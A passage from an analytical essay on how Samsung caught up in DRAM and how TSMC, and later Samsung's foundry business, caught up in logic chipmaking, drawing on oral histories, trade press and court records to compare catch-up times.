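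Unlike the later rows, the first two mostly show how late Samsung entered the market and how quickly it could put a purchased design into production, because it made its 64K and 256K chips from technology it had bought. Kim considers the 1M chip the first for which Samsung had mastered the design itself. Samsung therefore went from its first independent design to the front of the industry in about five years.

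### The slump and the 1986 agreement

Samsung entered the market shortly before prices collapsed. The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to about 30 cents a year later, as demand from American computer makers fell and Japanese producers cut their prices. By the end of 1986, Samsung had lost about 200 billion won (roughly $250 million) on chips.

Samsung kept building anyway. Its investment needs in 1984 and 1985 came to about three times its chip sales, and Kim reports that the group met them with profits from telecommunications equipment and consumer electronics. Hitachi had supported its chips in much the same way, but power in the Samsung group was more concentrated. Shin notes that professional managers ran the Japanese keiretsu quite loosely, while the family that owned a chaebol could move money between its companies and persist with a decision. Family control isn't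 generally better, because it would also have let Samsung lose even more money if DRAM prices had stayed low.

Prices recovered partly because of the 1986 chip agreement between the United States and Japan. American producers had accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling DRAMs at unfairly low prices. The agreement effectively set a minimum price for Japanese DRAMs, and when the United States threatened new duties in March 1987, Japan promised to raise prices by cutting production. American demand for computers was growing again, so 256K chips ran short. DRAM prices normally fall steeply as a generation ages, but the average price of a 256K chip rose slightly over the three years after the agreement.

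The price floor did not apply to Samsung, so it could undercut the Japanese and still make a good profit. Most American DRAM makers had already left the market, and American buyers wanted another supplier. Ernst says American chip and computer companies built up South Korean production to weaken the Japanese producers' control of prices. In 1988, about 70 percent of South Korea's semiconductor output went to foreign companies that sold it under their own names.

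Samsung's chip business turned a profit in 1987. Lee Kun-hee became chairman that year and, according to Okuyama, then chose to produce as many of the older 256K chips as possible while American and Japanese companies were moving on to newer ones. Samsung earned 320 billion won in 1988, more than its total losses through 1986. Kim cites a study that found the company had recovered five years of investment within one year.

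It's hard to say how much of this Samsung owed to the agreement, because the computer boom would have raised prices somewhat anyway. Japanese producers also gained an estimated $3–4 billion from the higher prices, so the agreement gave Samsung's rivals money to invest. Ernst considers it plausible that South Korea would have had a much harder time entering DRAM without the price floor and the American search for another supplier. That seems right to me, especially about the timing, because Samsung had spent heavily on 256K capacity during the slump and the shortage came just when that capacity was ready.

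### Larger wafers and stacked cells

Samsung used the money to invest more than its rivals. From 1987 to 1992, its chip division spent 39.8 percent of its revenue on plant and equipment, compared with 20.5 percent for the industry. Shin estimates that Samsung invested $396 million a year in DRAM from 1988 to 1991, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the largest Japanese investor.

Much of this went into 8-inch wafers, at a time when other companies were using 6-inch ones and only IBM had made the change. Samsung's managers had seen Japanese companies gain from moving early to 5-inch wafers. By Samsung's figures, 8-inch equipment cost 1.4 times as much per wafer and produced 1.8 times as much, which is about the ratio of the wafers' areas. The saving follows from

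relative investment per chip = relative investment per wafer ÷ relative output per wafer.

At list prices, investment per chip would have fallen by 22 percent (1.4 ÷ 1.8 = 0.78). Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much instead of 1.4, because equipment makers were in a recession and gave large discounts to a company willing to try their new machines. This cut its investment per chip by a third.

Japanese companies moved to 8-inch fabs later. *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry* (2012), a presentation by the market research firm VLSI Research, says they expanded heavily with 6-inch fabs in 1991 and so could not afford 8-inch ones in 1993. Bonds that had paid for earlier expansion were also coming due, and the yen had roughly doubled in value, from an average of 245 to the dollar in 1975–1985 to 119 in 1990–1995. Many Japanese managers also saw DRAM as a low-margin commodity and were putting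 money into custom chips. These developments weakened Samsung's rivals but had little to do with Samsung.

The other large bet was on the design of the memory cell. A DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and as cells shrank, a flat capacitor could no longer hold enough charge. Engineers could either dig a trench into the silicon and build the capacitor down its walls, or stack the capacitor above the surface. Both methods date from the 1M generation, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Larger and faster DRAM*, and the leading companies were evenly divided. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, chose trenches, while Hitachi chose stacking.

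Samsung's engineers disagreed about whether to use stacking or trenches. Moon credits Lee Kun-hee with settling the matter in 1987 by asking whether it wouldn't be easier to build upwards. Samsung officials gave Shin a more technical reason, that trenches made it difficult to shrink the chip further. Toshiba and NEC later had to switch to stacking partway through development because their yields fell, which delayed their 4M chips. Hitachi briefly took the lead before Samsung overtook it.

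Samsung may have judged this better than its rivals, but about half of the leading companies made the same choice, so a forecaster shouldn't assume the next latecomer will also choose correctly. The wafer decision is easier to credit to good judgement, because Samsung followed an example that had already worked.

Samsung also became unusually quick at moving from a working sample to mass production. Engineers from every stage took part in development from the beginning, and Samsung was the only major chipmaker with its design and production facilities on the same site. This let production engineers point out early when a design would be difficult to make. When a problem appeared, Samsung's teams would identify perhaps five possible causes and investigate them all at once, while other companies usually investigated one at a time, starting with the most likely.

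This helps explain how Samsung was the first to sell 16M chips even though a competitor had produced a sample earlier. Samsung took two years to get from development to mass production, while its competitors took three. It had also begun work on 16M chips before it finished its work on 4M, just as the Japanese had started on 64K before finishing 16K. The evidence on Samsung's methods comes largely from its own officials, but its yields suggest the methods worked. Kim cites a report that over 80 percent of its 4M chips were good in 1993.

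### The state's part

The South Korean government did not pick DRAM as a target and push Samsung into it. Its plans in the 1970s to promote chips had produced little. *The Korean Semiconductor Industry* (Mushkudiani, 2000) notes that a fund for electronics planned in 1969 did not exist until 1979. That year the government turned from industrial expansion to controlling inflation, and it had little enthusiasm when Samsung proposed another huge investment.

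A confidential report by the Korea Development Institute, a state research body, argued that a country could support a chip industry only if it had more than 100 million people, an income of over $10,000 per person and a home market that bought more than half of the industry's output. South Korea met none of these conditions, and Japan was the only East Asian country that met all three. One senior official said privately that DRAM would be Lee Byung-chul's first business failure.

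Other sources give the state a much larger role. According to K-Developedia, an online archive on South Korean development, the government selected a few chaebol and supported them with subsidised credit, exclusive licences and import barriers. *Strengthening semiconductor manufacturing* (Thorbecke, 2021) says that government loan guarantees allowed Samsung to meet the cost of entry. According to Okuyama, Lee concluded in 1982 that the business would succeed if the government actively backed it.

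These accounts conflict less when the types of support are separated. In the 1970s the state gave the chaebol loans at interest rates below inflation, on condition that they exported, and this helped them grow large enough to pay for DRAM later. Kim stresses this history but finds that the chaebol got no meaningful direct help with chips between 1983 and 1986, when they were losing the most money. Loan guarantees could still have lowered borrowing costs in those years, but the decision to enter the memory chip business and the risk of failure were mainly Samsung's.

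Direct support came with the joint 4M programme, which ran from October 1986 to March 1989. ETRI managed it, and Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar took part. The companies had asked for it in 1985, partly because foreign firms were becoming less willing to license technology. Joo explains that officials gave the programme a vague title about high-density chips because naming a product that only a few companies made might have provoked a trade complaint.

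ETRI describes an intense national effort, with its director holding progress meetings every morning. Kim gives a less flattering account, in which Samsung had already started on its own 4M chip and joined the programme for the money. Samsung refused to share its more advanced knowledge, the companies didn't trust one another, and they did all the research in their own laboratories. The programme therefore became a contest in which the state gave more subsidised credit to companies that met their targets and cut funds for those that didn't.

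Some knowledge still spread through the state's evaluation of the contest. Engineers from Hyundai and Goldstar sat on the committee that evaluated Samsung's work, alongside academics and ETRI staff, and so learned what Samsung had achieved. Kim thinks the programme helped these two companies most. According to an official at the science ministry, Samsung would have finished its chip anyway, but the programme shortened the development. The programme's plan also did not anticipate the winning design, since the targets that Joo reproduces include one for trench capacitors but none for stacked ones.

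The sums also suggest that the state's role was modest. It paid around $50 million for three companies over the whole programme, about an eighth of what Samsung alone was investing in DRAM each year. Later programmes for 16M, 64M and 256M chips mattered even less to the companies, and some of their staff told Kim that the credit was no longer worth the paperwork. As in Japan, the state probably sped up work that was already under way. It did more for Samsung through the cheap loans of the 1970s, though nobody designed those for DRAM.

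### When Samsung caught up

Samsung's share of the world memory market rose from almost nothing in 1984 to 1.4 percent in 1986 and 5.6 percent in 1988. According to Shin, Samsung took the lead in DRAM in 1992, when its 8-inch wafer lines began large-scale production, and in all memory in 1993. Okuyama dates the DRAM lead to 1993, when Samsung had 13.5 percent of the market and Toshiba had 12.8 percent. The one-year disagreement hardly matters because the margin was so small. Japan still had several large producers, and South Korea as a whole did not overtake it in memory until 1999.

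| Starting event | Years to Samsung's parity in DRAM (1989) | Years to Samsung's lead in DRAM (1992) | Years to South Korea's lead in memory (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of Korea Semiconductor, 1974 | 15 | 18 | 25 |
| Decision to make DRAM, 1983 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| First DRAM sales, 1984 | 5 | 8 | 15 |

Samsung's eight years from its first DRAM are not strictly comparable with Japan's ten. Japanese companies started when DRAM was new and had to work through the early generations, while Samsung started with a licensed 64K design and machines that other companies had already learned to use.

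Hyundai and Goldstar did well too. Goldstar entered DRAM only in 1989, using technology from Hitachi, and by 1994 the two companies ranked sixth and seventh in the world. But for estimating how often latecomers in memory succeed, the three South Korean companies are closer to one case than to three, because they all had rich parent groups, bought foreign designs and tools freely, and sold into a market where their Japanese rivals faced a price floor and then a much stronger yen.

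## Taiwan and TSMC from 1976 to 2018

Taiwan had no equivalent of Samsung in the 1970s. Most of its manufacturers were small, a few plants assembled chips for foreign companies, and only one university had ever run a semiconductor laboratory. *The Development Strategies for Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry* (Chang and Hsu, 1998) describes how the government instead paid a public body, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), to acquire a manufacturing process abroad and pass it on to private companies.

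### What RCA sold

The plan dates from a breakfast in Taipei in February 1974. Pan Wen-yuan, a research director at the American electronics company RCA, told Taiwan's economics minister that the island could establish a chip industry in four years for $10 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* The government then sent a licensing proposal to 14 American companies. RCA offered the best terms, and its fee was $3.5 million, according to DIGITIMES.

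D.Y. Yang, who led the training at RCA, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011) that many American companies didn't want to transfer technology or asked an impossible price. RCA, which was short of money, signed a contract in March 1976 covering a 7-micron process for CMOS chips (a micron is 1,000 nm). By then American companies had reached 3 microns. Chang and Hsu argue that an old process suited beginners, because RCA had complete documents for it, technicians who knew it well and products already on the market.

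About 36 people went to RCA. Designers stayed for twelve months and process engineers for nine, but some others stayed only a week or two. They learned testing, quality control, purchasing and accounting as well as design and manufacturing. Yang told his engineers to write down everything they saw in the factory, even the tissue for mopping the floor, because RCA's own staff didn't always know which details mattered. Robert Tsao of United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) told the Computer History Museum (2012) that he brought home RCA's complete planning and management rules after two months. The contract didn't cover how to make masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, so ITRI had to buy that technology separately.

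ITRI's demonstration plant began making chips for electronic watches in 1977. Its yield, the share of chips that worked, soon at least matched that of RCA, which had taught ITRI, but sources disagree on when it moved ahead. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance* says that within six months 70 percent of the plant's chips worked, compared with 50 percent at RCA. Business Next gives a higher yield, 81 percent by December 1977, but says this only matched RCA's. Chintay Shih, the first plant manager, told Taiwan Today that the plant passed RCA's yields "in a few years".

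Yang attributes the yields to the staff, who were university graduates doing work that RCA gave to less educated workers, and to a cleaner plant with some newer machines. For example, ITRI had rejected the ion implanter that RCA recommended and bought a more modern one at its own risk. But these were simple chips made with an old process, so the yields showed that Taiwan could run a fab well but gave little indication of how far it was from the frontier.

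The cost of this is uncertain. Business Next says ITRI spent $120 million on foreign chip technology from 1976 to 1980. That looks much too high compared with Pan's $10 million, or with the NT$670 million (roughly $18 million) the government spent on ITRI's next four-year chip project.

### Founding TSMC

In 1980 ITRI spun off UMC, Taiwan's first chip manufacturer, with part of the demonstration plant's team and technology. UMC began trial production in April 1982 and broke even that November. Meanwhile, ITRI advanced from a 7-micron process to 3 microns by 1983 and about 1 micron by 1988. Small Taiwanese companies also began designing chips during this period, but they had no factories to make them.

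Morris Chang became ITRI's president in 1985. He had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments (TI), where he ran the semiconductor business, and had then been president of General Instrument, another American electronics company. He founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in February 1987 to make other companies' chips and none of its own.

The government's development fund took 48.3 percent of TSMC and the Dutch electronics company Philips took 27.5 percent. The rest came from Taiwanese companies that "had their arms twisted by the government", according to James, in *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane*, a technical history for the research firm TechInsights. The first round raised $48 million, and two more in 1988 brought the total to $282 million. ITRI transferred about 150 people to the new company and rented it a fab.

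Philips was the only foreign chipmaker willing to invest in TSMC. SemiWiki, an industry website, reports that Intel and TI both declined. James puts Philips's investment at about $13 million, or 27.5 percent of the first round. SemiWiki's figure is $58 million, which probably includes later investment. Philips also supplied manufacturing technology and patents, and TSMC's first chief executive, James Dykes, had worked for its American subsidiary. TI's 1986 patent lawsuit against Samsung suggests that the patents may have mattered as much as the money.

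Philips was also a customer. TSMC started with ITRI's 2- and 3.5-micron processes but soon added a 3-micron process adapted for Philips. James thinks this was the first process TSMC ran in serious volume. TSMC began with a plant, a process and a customer, whereas a new chipmaker usually has to build a plant and develop a process before it can look for buyers.

### Customers who could wait

TSMC was about two generations behind the most advanced chipmakers in January 1988, when Dykes described the company to American investors in a speech recounted in *TSMC 30 Years Ago Today* (McLellan, 2018). Investors apparently wanted to know who would need all of TSMC's capacity. A DRAM maker in the same position would have had trouble answering, because DRAM prices fall so fast.

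Before TSMC, fabless companies had few good options. They bought spare capacity from integrated producers, who often dropped them when demand recovered. *Semiconductor History being made in the 1980’s* (Hutcheson, 2017) reports that some producers also copied their customers' designs and sold the chips themselves. When TSMC asked potential customers what they wanted, they most often said that a foundry should be a partner and not a competitor. TSMC's process was old, but it could credibly promise this because it had no products of its own.

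The number of such customers was also about to grow. Hutcheson points out that a leading fab cost less than $10 million in the 1970s and about $100 million by 1987, more than venture capitalists could fund. New design software let engineers design chips without working in a fab, so start-ups could now design chips that they could not afford to make themselves. By 2007 these fabless companies had $50 billion in revenue, according to the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang* (2007).

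Most of TSMC's customers didn't need the newest process. In 2000 TSMC expected to devote 5 percent of its capacity to 0.18-micron chips, its most advanced generation in volume production, and 35 percent to 0.35-micron chips, two generations older. In 2006, half of its sales still came from chips made on 0.15-micron and older processes. TSMC could therefore earn money from old processes while it worked on new ones.

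A foundry also has an advantage in scale, as Shang-Yi Chiang, TSMC's research chief from 1997, explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). A line for 16 nm chips needs about 300 machines. Some process 300 wafers an hour and others only three, so a small fab leaves its fast machines idle most of the time. By his estimate, a fab needs at least 30,000 wafers a month to be competitive. Few chip designers could fill such a fab alone, but a foundry can combine their orders. Chiang also thinks a company needs about $40 billion in revenue to afford the roughly $2 billion cost of developing a leading process.

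For its first decade, the foundry model did little to close the technical gap. TSMC focused on minimizing cost and used conservative processes, so customers who wanted fast chips went to IBM. Diefendorff (2000), in *TSMC Sets Sights on #1*, reports that TSMC changed course after noticing that whenever it offered a faster process, customers wanted it.

### From two years behind to first at 7 nm

The American chip industry's trade association published a roadmap of when each generation should enter production. TSMC was two years behind it at 0.35 micron in 1997 and matched it at 0.18 micron in 1999. The table draws on Diefendorff and James, and on Chang and Hsu and McLellan for the early years.

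| Generation | Date in Taiwan | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 7 micron | 1977 (ITRI) | American companies already at 3 micron |
| 1.5 to 2 micron | 1988 | About two generations behind |
| 0.35 micron | 1997 | Two years behind the roadmap |
| 0.18 micron | 1999 | On the roadmap |
| 0.13 micron, with copper and improved insulation | 2003 | Ahead of Intel and IBM in wiring |
| 90 nm | 2004 | Behind Intel in transistors |
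| 40 nm | 2009 | One to two years behind Intel's 45 nm |
| 7 nm | 2018 | First to volume |

James broadly agrees that TSMC reached parity with IBM and Intel at 0.18 micron, though perhaps a few months after them. But TSMC's standard 0.18-micron transistors were about 35 percent slower than IBM's and Intel's, by Diefendorff's estimate, and its fastest version was still 6 to 10 percent slower. Chiang also remembers TSMC's progress as less orderly than the roadmap suggests. A new insulating material passed every test in development but proved unreliable in volume production, and his engineers worked through Christmas and two New Years to replace it.

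This failure helped TSMC at 0.13 micron. Chipmakers were then switching from aluminium wires to copper, which conducts better, and looking for insulation between the wires that would let signals travel faster. IBM had worked on copper for more than ten years. TSMC had no experience with copper when IBM announced its process, but had it working in its own 0.25-micron process within a year. For insulation, IBM chose SiLK, a material spun onto the wafer as a liquid. In June 2000 Diefendorff expected TSMC to settle on SiLK or something similar. Chiang, who had just had trouble with a spun-on material, chose a film deposited from vapor using equipment from the American toolmaker Applied Materials. SiLK turned out to be unreliable, and TSMC became the first company to ship chips in volume with both copper and the improved insulation.

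TSMC began volume production at 0.13 micron later than it had promised. In March 2000 it expected high-volume production in the third quarter of 2001 (TSMC 2000), and that September it said customers' designs were more than a year ahead of the roadmap. James dates the volume launch to 2002 and the version with improved insulation to 2003. Chinese announcements call for the same caution, since a finished design or a test chip can precede volume production by two years or more.

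The lead ended at 90 nm, when Intel moved ahead by straining the silicon in its transistors, which lets current flow faster. In 2007, at 45 nm, Intel replaced the transistor's silicon gate with metal and used a better insulator beneath it. TSMC kept the older gate and still had trouble, because yields varied widely with the layout of each customer's chip. It adopted metal gates only at 28 nm, a generation that reached 22 percent of its revenue at the end of 2012, according to James.

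Chiang says that TSMC usually waited for Intel to try a new kind of transistor and followed one generation later. Intel could afford the risk because its processors brought in about $20,000 a wafer, while TSMC could charge only about $4,000. In 2009 he started a project to beat Intel's transistors, and it failed.

TSMC moved ahead in 2018, when it became the first company to make 7 nm chips in volume. It used immersion DUV, before it adopted ASML's EUV machines. Intel's roughly equivalent process, which Intel called 10 nm, reached volume in 2019 after years of delay.

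Even the 2018 date is open to dispute. In 2022 Chiang said that TSMC had not really been ahead three years earlier, because Intel's transistors still performed better, and that Intel had only recently fallen "a little bit behind". He had left TSMC's management in 2013, so he was judging the 7 nm generation from outside. The year 2018 is the better date for a forecast about who can make the densest chips in quantity, but it's probably a few years too early for one about the fastest transistors.

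### Three different catch-up times

How long TSMC took to catch up depends on which rivals it is compared with. It led the market for pure foundry services from the start because it created that market, and by the end of 2006 it was more than 2.5 times the size of any other foundry. It took longer to gain a technical lead over other foundries. Diefendorff found TSMC and UMC too close to rank in 2000, and TSMC took a clear lead only with its 0.13-micron process.

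| Starting event | Years to parity on the roadmap (1999) | Years to a technical lead over other foundries (2003) | Years to a lead over Intel (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA agreement, 1976 | 23 | 27 | 42 |
| Founding of TSMC, 1987 | 12 | 16 | 31 |
| TSMC's 0.35-micron process, 1997 | 2 | 6 | 21 |

TSMC took twelve years from its founding to reach parity. The most comparable figure for Samsung is five years from its first DRAM sales, which suggests that catching up took longer in logic than in DRAM. For a forecast based on TSMC overtaking Intel, the relevant figure is 31 years. TSMC's parity was also temporary, because it fell behind again at 40 nm. Neither Japan nor Samsung had a similar setback on the way to leading in DRAM.

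TSMC took the final step into the lead partly because of Intel's mistakes. Chiang, who has every reason to praise his own team, says TSMC did nothing special and just avoided major mistakes, while first UMC and then Intel made them. A follower that stays within a generation of the leader can take advantage of such a mistake, but nobody could have predicted when Intel would make one.

### Learning from customers and toolmakers

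TSMC closed most of its gap between 1997 and 1999, and Chiang attributes this largely to faster experiments. Engineers simulate a process, run test wafers, measure them and try again. In his account, a generation takes about six of these learning cycles, so

development time = number of learning cycles × time per cycle.

Managers from American chipmakers told Chiang that they needed two years per generation, or about four months per cycle, and asked how TSMC could do it in a year or a year and a half. He answered that his research engineers worked three shifts, so test wafers moved through the fab all night. At that pace, TSMC would gain six months to a year on its rivals with each generation and close a two-year gap in two to four generations. It took two, from 0.35 to 0.18 micron. Rivals' compliments over dinner are weak evidence, and Chiang admits that the night shift was less productive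 than the day shift, but the time TSMC took to catch up is consistent with the pace he described.

The dinner was at a meeting of Sematech, a US-based research consortium of chipmakers. TSMC was a member, and Chiang sat on Sematech's board with people from Intel, IBM, TI and Motorola, several of whom were his customers. He found that they exchanged information more freely there than in sales meetings.

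Toolmakers carried knowledge from one chipmaker to another. Chiang told Diefendorff that the companies selling copper equipment had made the switch to copper simple, which helps explain how TSMC nearly matched IBM's ten years of work in one year. TSMC also helped toolmakers develop new equipment. It was one of the first companies to work on immersion lithography with ASML and its Japanese rival Nikon. It received its first ASML immersion machine in 2004, and by early 2006 defects on its test wafers were close to the level needed for production. A chipmaker that helps a toolmaker in this way gets early practice with the machine and a say in its design.

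In 2000 TSMC gave selected customers and five design-software companies a common test chip for its 0.13-micron process, so that the software would correctly predict how new chips would behave. Morris Chang called this network of customers and suppliers the "Grand Alliance", according to SemiWiki's *In Their Own Words*. By the end of 2009 TSMC was making more than 7,000 products for over 400 customers, who supplied the designs. The variety of designs could be a burden, as the layout problems at 40 nm showed, and TSMC responded by restricting the layouts it would accept at 28 nm. But the variety also exposed faults that a company making only its own processors might never see.

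Customers could also correct TSMC's expensive mistakes. Around 2010 Chiang's engineers developed a way to place several chips side by side on a piece of silicon, which made the connections between them much faster. Its only customer ordered just 50 wafers a month. Then a Qualcomm executive mentioned at dinner that he would pay no more than one cent per square millimeter, while TSMC's cost was seven cents. Chiang asked for a simpler version at one cent, and he credits it with winning Apple's commitment to TSMC. According to SemiWiki, Apple then became the first customer for each new process. This gave TSMC a large order to plan around every year. TSMC also moved in smaller steps than its rivals, often shrinking a process by about 10 percent between full generations.

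### Engineers who came back

Taiwan had a large supply of engineers abroad. Chiang estimates that 80 percent of his electrical engineering class at National Taiwan University left for American graduate schools in the summer of 1969. He studied at Princeton and Stanford, then worked at TI and spent 17 years at Hewlett-Packard.

When Chiang joined TSMC in 1997, its research department had 120 people with little experience. One engineer, for instance, chose transistor settings that met the specification without checking whether a small deviation in manufacturing would ruin the transistors. Chiang was the fourth head of research during the development of the 0.25-micron process, and he used what he had learned at Hewlett-Packard to solve some of its remaining problems. TSMC gave him a signing bonus in shares worth more than Hewlett-Packard would have paid him in salary until he was 65.

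Others brought more specialised knowledge. Burn Lin came from IBM and did pioneering work on immersion lithography. Chenming Hu, TSMC's chief technology officer from 2001 to 2004, had published the first paper on the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin. TSMC put FinFETs into production in 2015. Morris Chang also hired many former colleagues from TI as managers, according to the National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute*. Expertise later left TSMC too, as when the engineer Liang Mong-song moved to Samsung.

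Returning engineers were only part of the reason for TSMC's success. Its plant in Camas, Washington, was performing badly in 1999, so a vice president called in 20 people in Taiwan, one by one, and told them to be ready in three weeks to go there for two years. They went and fixed the plant. Chiang considers this commitment one of the main reasons TSMC succeeded, and says that younger employees lack it.

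### Did the state create TSMC?

The executives interviewed by the South China Morning Post all agreed that Taiwan would have no chip industry without the government's direction in the 1970s. The evidence supports them on TSMC's founding. The state paid for the RCA licence, trained the engineers, built the plant, provided almost half the capital and pressed private companies to provide much of the rest. No Taiwanese company could have done this, whereas Samsung could fund its own DRAM business.

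The government kept paying after 1987, budgeting NT$7 billion (about $260 million) from 1990 to 1995 for ITRI to develop processes smaller than 1 micron. TSMC and UMC each contributed NT$129 million and sent engineers to take part. Even with this help, TSMC was two years behind the roadmap in 1997. The project used memory chips to test its processes, but Taiwan's DRAM makers never matched TSMC's success. ITRI's method also worked less well in biotechnology. Taiwan made that field a priority in 1982, but the National Academies' account describes the results thirty years later as modest.

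By the time TSMC caught up, it could fund itself. In 1999 it spent $72 million on process research out of sales of $2.3 billion, and much of that revenue came from foreign companies. Philips had supplied technology, patents and early orders that the Taiwanese government did not have. American customers such as Altera, Nvidia, Qualcomm and eventually Apple then gave TSMC a reason to develop each new process generation and the money to do it.

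UMC is the best test of how much public support can explain. It came out of the same institute as TSMC with the same RCA technology, started seven years earlier and had annual sales of about $100 million when TSMC was beginning. It became a pure foundry in the 1990s and was still close to TSMC in 2000. But at 0.13 micron UMC joined IBM's development group and used SiLK, while TSMC developed its own process. AmCham Taiwan's *Inside Taiwan’s First Semiconductor Company* (2025) says UMC once competed at the front of the industry but has since turned to specialised chips.

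## Samsung in contract logic manufacturing since 2005

When Samsung began making logic chips for other companies in 2005, it had almost every advantage a latecomer could have. It led the world in DRAM and flash memory, it had run advanced fabs for twenty years, and toolmakers were willing to sell to it. It had also designed processors for its own phones and for HP's handheld computers. TSMC had started with far less money and an old process. If money, experience in memory and unrestricted access to tools are enough to lead in logic, Samsung should have become the leader.

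### IBM's process and Apple's orders

Samsung joined IBM and Chartered Semiconductor, a foundry in Singapore, to develop the 65 nm generation. A history published by SemiWiki puts the estimated cost at $5 billion or more, so even Samsung had good reason to want partners. IBM piloted the process at its plant in Fishkill, New York, and Samsung prepared to bring it to Giheung in early 2006. There was reason to doubt that the partnership would make Samsung a leading foundry, because UMC had fallen behind TSMC after joining IBM's development group at 0.13 micron. In November 2005 Samsung announced its first major foundry customer, Qualcomm, and a few months later it hired Ana Molnar Hunter from Chartered to run its foundry business.

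Samsung won Apple's processor orders largely because it could also supply flash memory. In 2005 Apple was about to launch the iPod nano and needed a huge amount of flash. Samsung pledged 40 percent of its flash capacity at a 30 percent discount, then designed an iPod processor that it could sell together with the memory. PortalPlayer, which had supplied the earlier processors, could not match the bundle. The first iPhone, released in 2007, also used a processor made by Samsung.

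The iPod chip used a 0.18-micron process, which TSMC had reached in 1999, and the iPhone chip used a 90 nm process, which TSMC had reached in 2004. These orders are therefore not evidence that Samsung was near the frontier.

Unlike TSMC, Samsung also competed with its customers. In June 2010, the month Apple released the iPhone 4, Samsung released its first Galaxy S phone, with a 45 nm processor built around the same core as Apple's.

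### Ahead of TSMC at 14 nm

Samsung moved quickly through the next process generations. Its plant in Austin, Texas, was running a 32 nm process with metal gates by October 2011, and Samsung was selling a phone with a 20 nm processor by September 2014. That December it began mass-producing 14 nm chips with FinFETs, transistors with raised fins that TSMC was also about to adopt.

TSMC did not expect to mass-produce its equivalent, which it called 16 nm, until the second half of 2015, according to *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015), an article in Taiwan's CommonWealth Magazine. Morris Chang told investors in January 2015 that "we have fallen a little behind." Samsung had passed TSMC nine years after getting its first major foundry customer, but it had not passed Intel, which already made FinFETs.

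The brokerage CLSA estimated that TSMC, which had received all of Apple's processor orders in 2014, would miss out on 80 percent of Apple's additional orders. But Samsung's lead lasted about one product cycle. Apple bought its 2015 phone processor from both companies and its 2016 processor from TSMC alone.

### Liang Mong-song and the courts

Chen's article gives much of the credit for Samsung's lead to the engineer Liang Mong-song, whom it calls a turncoat. Liang worked at the American chipmaker AMD before joining TSMC in 1992. When Taiwan's government honoured the team behind TSMC's 0.13-micron process, it ranked his contribution second, after Shang-Yi Chiang's. Business Next counts nearly 500 TSMC patents that name him, and he was deeply involved in TSMC's FinFET research. In 2006 TSMC passed him over for one of its two top research posts and put him in charge of a programme on mature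 technologies, which he took as a demotion.

Liang left TSMC in 2009 and became a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University, which is affiliated with Samsung. His agreement not to work for a competitor expired in February 2011. In July he became chief technology officer of Samsung's logic division, and TSMC sued him later that year.

According to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a law firm's summary, TSMC asked Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court to stop Liang from disclosing its trade secrets, from telling Samsung about its research staff, and from working for Samsung at all. The court granted the first two requests but refused the third because the agreement had expired.

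In May 2014 the same court reversed itself on appeal and barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. TSMC had produced new evidence that his teaching took place at Samsung's in-house institute, inside a factory complex, and that his ten students were veteran Samsung employees. No Taiwanese court had previously barred an executive from joining a competitor after a non-compete agreement had run out. When the Supreme Court dismissed Liang's appeal in August 2015, the ban had about four months left, and Samsung had already been mass-producing 14 nm chips for eight months.

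The courts restricted what Liang could do in future. They did not rule that Samsung's process came from TSMC, and Samsung was not a defendant.

TSMC submitted the most direct evidence of copying, a report by outside experts who had examined four generations of chips with electron microscopes. They found that Samsung's 65 nm chips resembled IBM's, as one would expect, but that its 45, 32 and 28 nm chips increasingly resembled TSMC's. At 28 nm, for instance, a silicon-germanium part of Samsung's transistors was diamond-shaped, as in TSMC's, while IBM's was U-shaped. The experts thought it might not be possible to tell Samsung's and TSMC's FinFET chips apart by structure alone.

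This is suggestive, but TSMC chose the evidence, and companies can also learn such shapes by taking rivals' chips apart. The dates also weaken the case, because Samsung was selling phones with 45 nm processors ten months after Liang arrived at the university, which is very little time to change a process and bring it into volume production. He could have influenced the later generations much more.

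### What one engineer can carry

A senior engineer knows which materials and structures worked, which failed after a year of effort, how tightly to control each step, and which former colleagues are worth hiring. Five of Liang's former colleagues followed him to Samsung. Chiang describes process development in terms of learning cycles. A senior engineer's knowledge can reduce the number of cycles a new process needs, but it does little to shorten each cycle, because that depends on how fast wafers move through the fab.

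Liang couldn't bring the fab, the hundreds of engineers who tune each machine, or the customers whose designs expose faults. ExtremeTech (2015) made a similar objection to CommonWealth's story, arguing that no individual could sustain a lead that depends on huge capital spending and years of steady improvement. Samsung had all of that before Liang arrived. He probably brought its 14 nm process forward, perhaps by enough to beat TSMC, but he would have achieved much less at a company with poor tools and few experienced staff. By 2017 he had moved again, to China's SMIC.

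### EUV and a new transistor

Samsung next tried to gain an advantage by adopting new technology early. In October 2018 it announced that it had begun 7 nm production with EUV. EUV saves steps because one exposure can replace several, but a chipmaker that adopts it early has to deal with problems in the machines, the light-sensitive resist and the reticles while also introducing a new process. TSMC avoided these problems by starting 7 nm production without EUV, and was already making the chips in volume when Samsung made its announcement.

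Samsung switched from FinFETs to gate-all-around transistors at 3 nm. The gate of a FinFET controls the current from three sides of the fin, while a gate-all-around transistor's gate surrounds the channel completely, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Samsung announced production of 3 nm chips with these transistors in June 2022, about six months before TSMC began volume production of its 3 nm chips, which still used FinFETs.

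Samsung was first again at 3 nm, but it had trouble making the chips. According to figures from the market research firm TrendForce, posted on SemiWiki, it lost customers because of low yields. Some had left earlier. Qualcomm, Samsung's first major foundry customer, moved its best phone processor from Samsung's 4 nm process to TSMC's in 2022.

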